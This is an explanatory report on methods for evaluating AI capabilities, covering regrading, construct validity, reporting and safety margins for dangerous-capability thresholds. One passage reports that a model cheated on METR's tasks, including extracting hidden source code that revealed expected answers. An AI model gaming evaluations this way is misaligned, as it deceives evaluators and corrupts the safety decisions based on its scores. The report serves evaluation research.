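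Mixing passes with failures also tests the graders. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers judge each task before seeing the automated analysis, which reduces the risk that they simply agreed with it. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was never the most common verdict on a task. Without unflagged tasks to compare, it is hard to know how often they would have called a sound task broken.

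METR is more cautious about overturning passes than failures. It recommends changing and rerunning a task after an undeserved success only if the task has a clear bug or people now find it much easier than before. It worries that a company could make a dangerous model look safe by dismissing its successes as flukes. That is a good reason not to let the company choose which passes to recheck, but rechecking random, blind samples also solves the problem and gives a less biased estimate.

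### Comparing with an outside measure

All the checks so far use the same 200 problems, so they can't reveal a fault in the choice of problems. The tester looks for another measure of the same ability. An accounting firm supplies 25 finished jobs, and the model gets 15 right, or 60%. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few jobs the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%.

An outside measure is most useful when the main result depends on a disputed decision. METR (2026) had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

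| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This was a reasonable way to rule out the most extreme interpretation of the figures, but it was weaker than a second independent test would have been, because OpenAI had supplied the other scores and a trend can't be used to detect a model that departs from it.

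Two tests of the same subject can rank models differently. In both CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, models rate how dangerous software flaws are, but Berriche and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the two tests' results for the same ten models. At that correlation, the tests put about 29 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order, compared with about 22 by chance. The tests use different scoring rules, which probably explains some of the disagreement. When two tests conflict, the tester has to check both pipelines before deciding which result to believe.

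### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept that people take it to measure. Reliability is whether repeating the test would give consistent results. A test can be reliable without being valid, as a bathroom scale would be if someone used it to measure height. Most of the faults in the accounting example made the score a poor measure of performance on these 200 problems. Even after the tester corrects those faults, the problems may be a poor sample of accounting. For example, if they all come from tidy files, a score of 59% could be accurate for the test but far too high as an estimate of performance at a firm whose clients send photographs of receipts.

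*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread gaps that undermine the benchmarks' construct validity. It offers eight recommendations and a checklist for designing benchmarks and interpreting their results.

In their cybersecurity audit, for example, Berriche and colleagues used four language models to sort a sample of benchmark questions into those that test knowledge and those that require analysis. More than 95% of the questions tested knowledge in four of the eight benchmarks, while more than 95% required analysis in AthenaBench. A model that analyses attacks well but remembers few facts would look weak on half of the benchmarks and strong on AthenaBench, although all eight are presented as cybersecurity tests.

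Berriche and colleagues also found that a single factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks and ten models, so a model that did well on one task usually did well on the others. This makes it hard to use the scores as evidence of any particular security skill, because general ability could explain nearly all the differences. But the ten models ranged from small to very strong, and such a mixed group would probably show a similar pattern on almost any set of tests. Testing more evenly matched models would show more clearly whether the tasks measure different skills.

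Researchers usually support a claim of validity by arguing for each link between the test and the concept. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* asks evaluators to state whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related to it or predicts a real-world result. It also warns that automatic grading can lead designers to favour whatever is easy to score by machine. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to expect a justification for every benchmark and metric, and notes that wide use doesn't make a benchmark valid.

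### Where the published guidance agrees

METR, Verma and the International Network recommend adjusting the procedure on problems that don't count toward the final score. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly warns against letting information leak from the test into the tuning. Berriche and colleagues, Verma and the Network want evaluators to keep the raw responses and document the exact settings. The Network's document builds on the draft practices that NIST released in January 2026, which cover choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

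The main disagreement is about how much to help the model. METR recommends using the best available version of the model and harness, and fixing spurious failures even during the final test. Berriche and colleagues ran every model through one standard pipeline because they wanted to compare models. The Network's solution is to grade all models the same way but let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find what each model can do. This seems right, since a different grader would change what the score means, while a better prompt only gives the model a fairer chance to score well.

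The approaches also differ in cost:

| Source | Distinctive advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Fix spurious failures during the test, and explain every remaining failure | A small, experienced team for about a month |
| AI Security Institute | Run a baseline and a pilot study, and share attempts that didn't help | Staff time and extra runs |
| International Network | Separate tuning from final testing, and check automatic graders against people | Fewer problems for the final score, and human grading |
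| Berriche and colleagues | Publish a full description of the pipeline for each task | Documentation and storage |
| Verma | Complete a one-page checklist before the run and before accepting the score | Record-keeping and some manual checks |

The one-month estimate is METR's own, and METR also warns that finding and correcting failures during the test can take a lot of work. It described its 2024 guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

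Testing with large token budgets can cost far more than using any checklist. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with ten attempts per task. One model could therefore use up to 30 billion tokens on these tasks, although many attempts would have ended early.

The International Network does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. The accounting example suggests starting with logging outcomes, continuing truncated responses and re-scoring stored ones, since these cheap steps raised the score by 17 points, while the 60 human gradings raised it by 2. But a cheap check of the software would have missed most of the faults in SciCode, because finding them took specialist knowledge. Reading 20 or 30 failures early is a good way to find out which kind of problem a benchmark has.

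### Reporting the result

A useful report states the result together with the conditions that produced it. Verma puts this as reading a result as "a sentence, not a scalar". For the accounting test, the report could read:

> The model solved an estimated 59% of 200 accounting problems with one attempt at each (95% interval for similar problems: 51% to 68%). It had Python, no internet access and enough tokens for the score to level off. Three refusals count as failures. The model scored 40% under the original procedure.

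The full report would also give the model and harness versions, the token budget, the date of the run, and the rules for extraction and grading. Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing the pipeline description in a machine-readable form so that others can check whether two scores are comparable. McFadyen and colleagues would add a curve of performance against computing budget.

The 59% is best read as a lower bound on the model's capability, but it is still an estimate with sampling error. Allowing for that error, the model can solve at least 52% of such problems under these conditions, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the passes are genuine, which is another reason to regrade them.

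#### The margin for safety decisions

A safety decision needs an upper bound. Suppose the same results came from a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could solve 80% of the problems. The developer would then need to know whether the model could reach 80% for someone who tried harder than the tester. Allowing for sampling error gives an upper bound of about 66%. The developer should add a safety margin to that figure for the gains that other people might get from better prompts, tools or training.

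No standard figure exists for this margin. METR's guidelines require evaluators to declare that their margin is large enough, but don't specify a size. METR has also published a short outline of research that could help set one. The AI Security Institute reports that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

A developer could convert that range into percentage points using how scores on the test rise with training. If each doubling of training compute adds 4 points, a 5- to 20-fold increase would add about 9 to 17 points. The upper estimate for the dangerous skill would then be between 76% and 84%, so the developer could not rule out that the model reaches the 80% threshold. This calculation is rough and may be too cautious for a model that already has good tools and prompts, because the Institute's comparison starts from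 a simple query. But a developer who looked only at the original 40% would have thought the model was far below the threshold.

The developer could then apply the safeguards or do more elicitation to narrow the range. METR suggests having a second team try to improve the score significantly, and later comparing the projected abilities with what agents achieve. If evaluators published these comparisons regularly, future safety margins could be based on measured errors instead of judgement.
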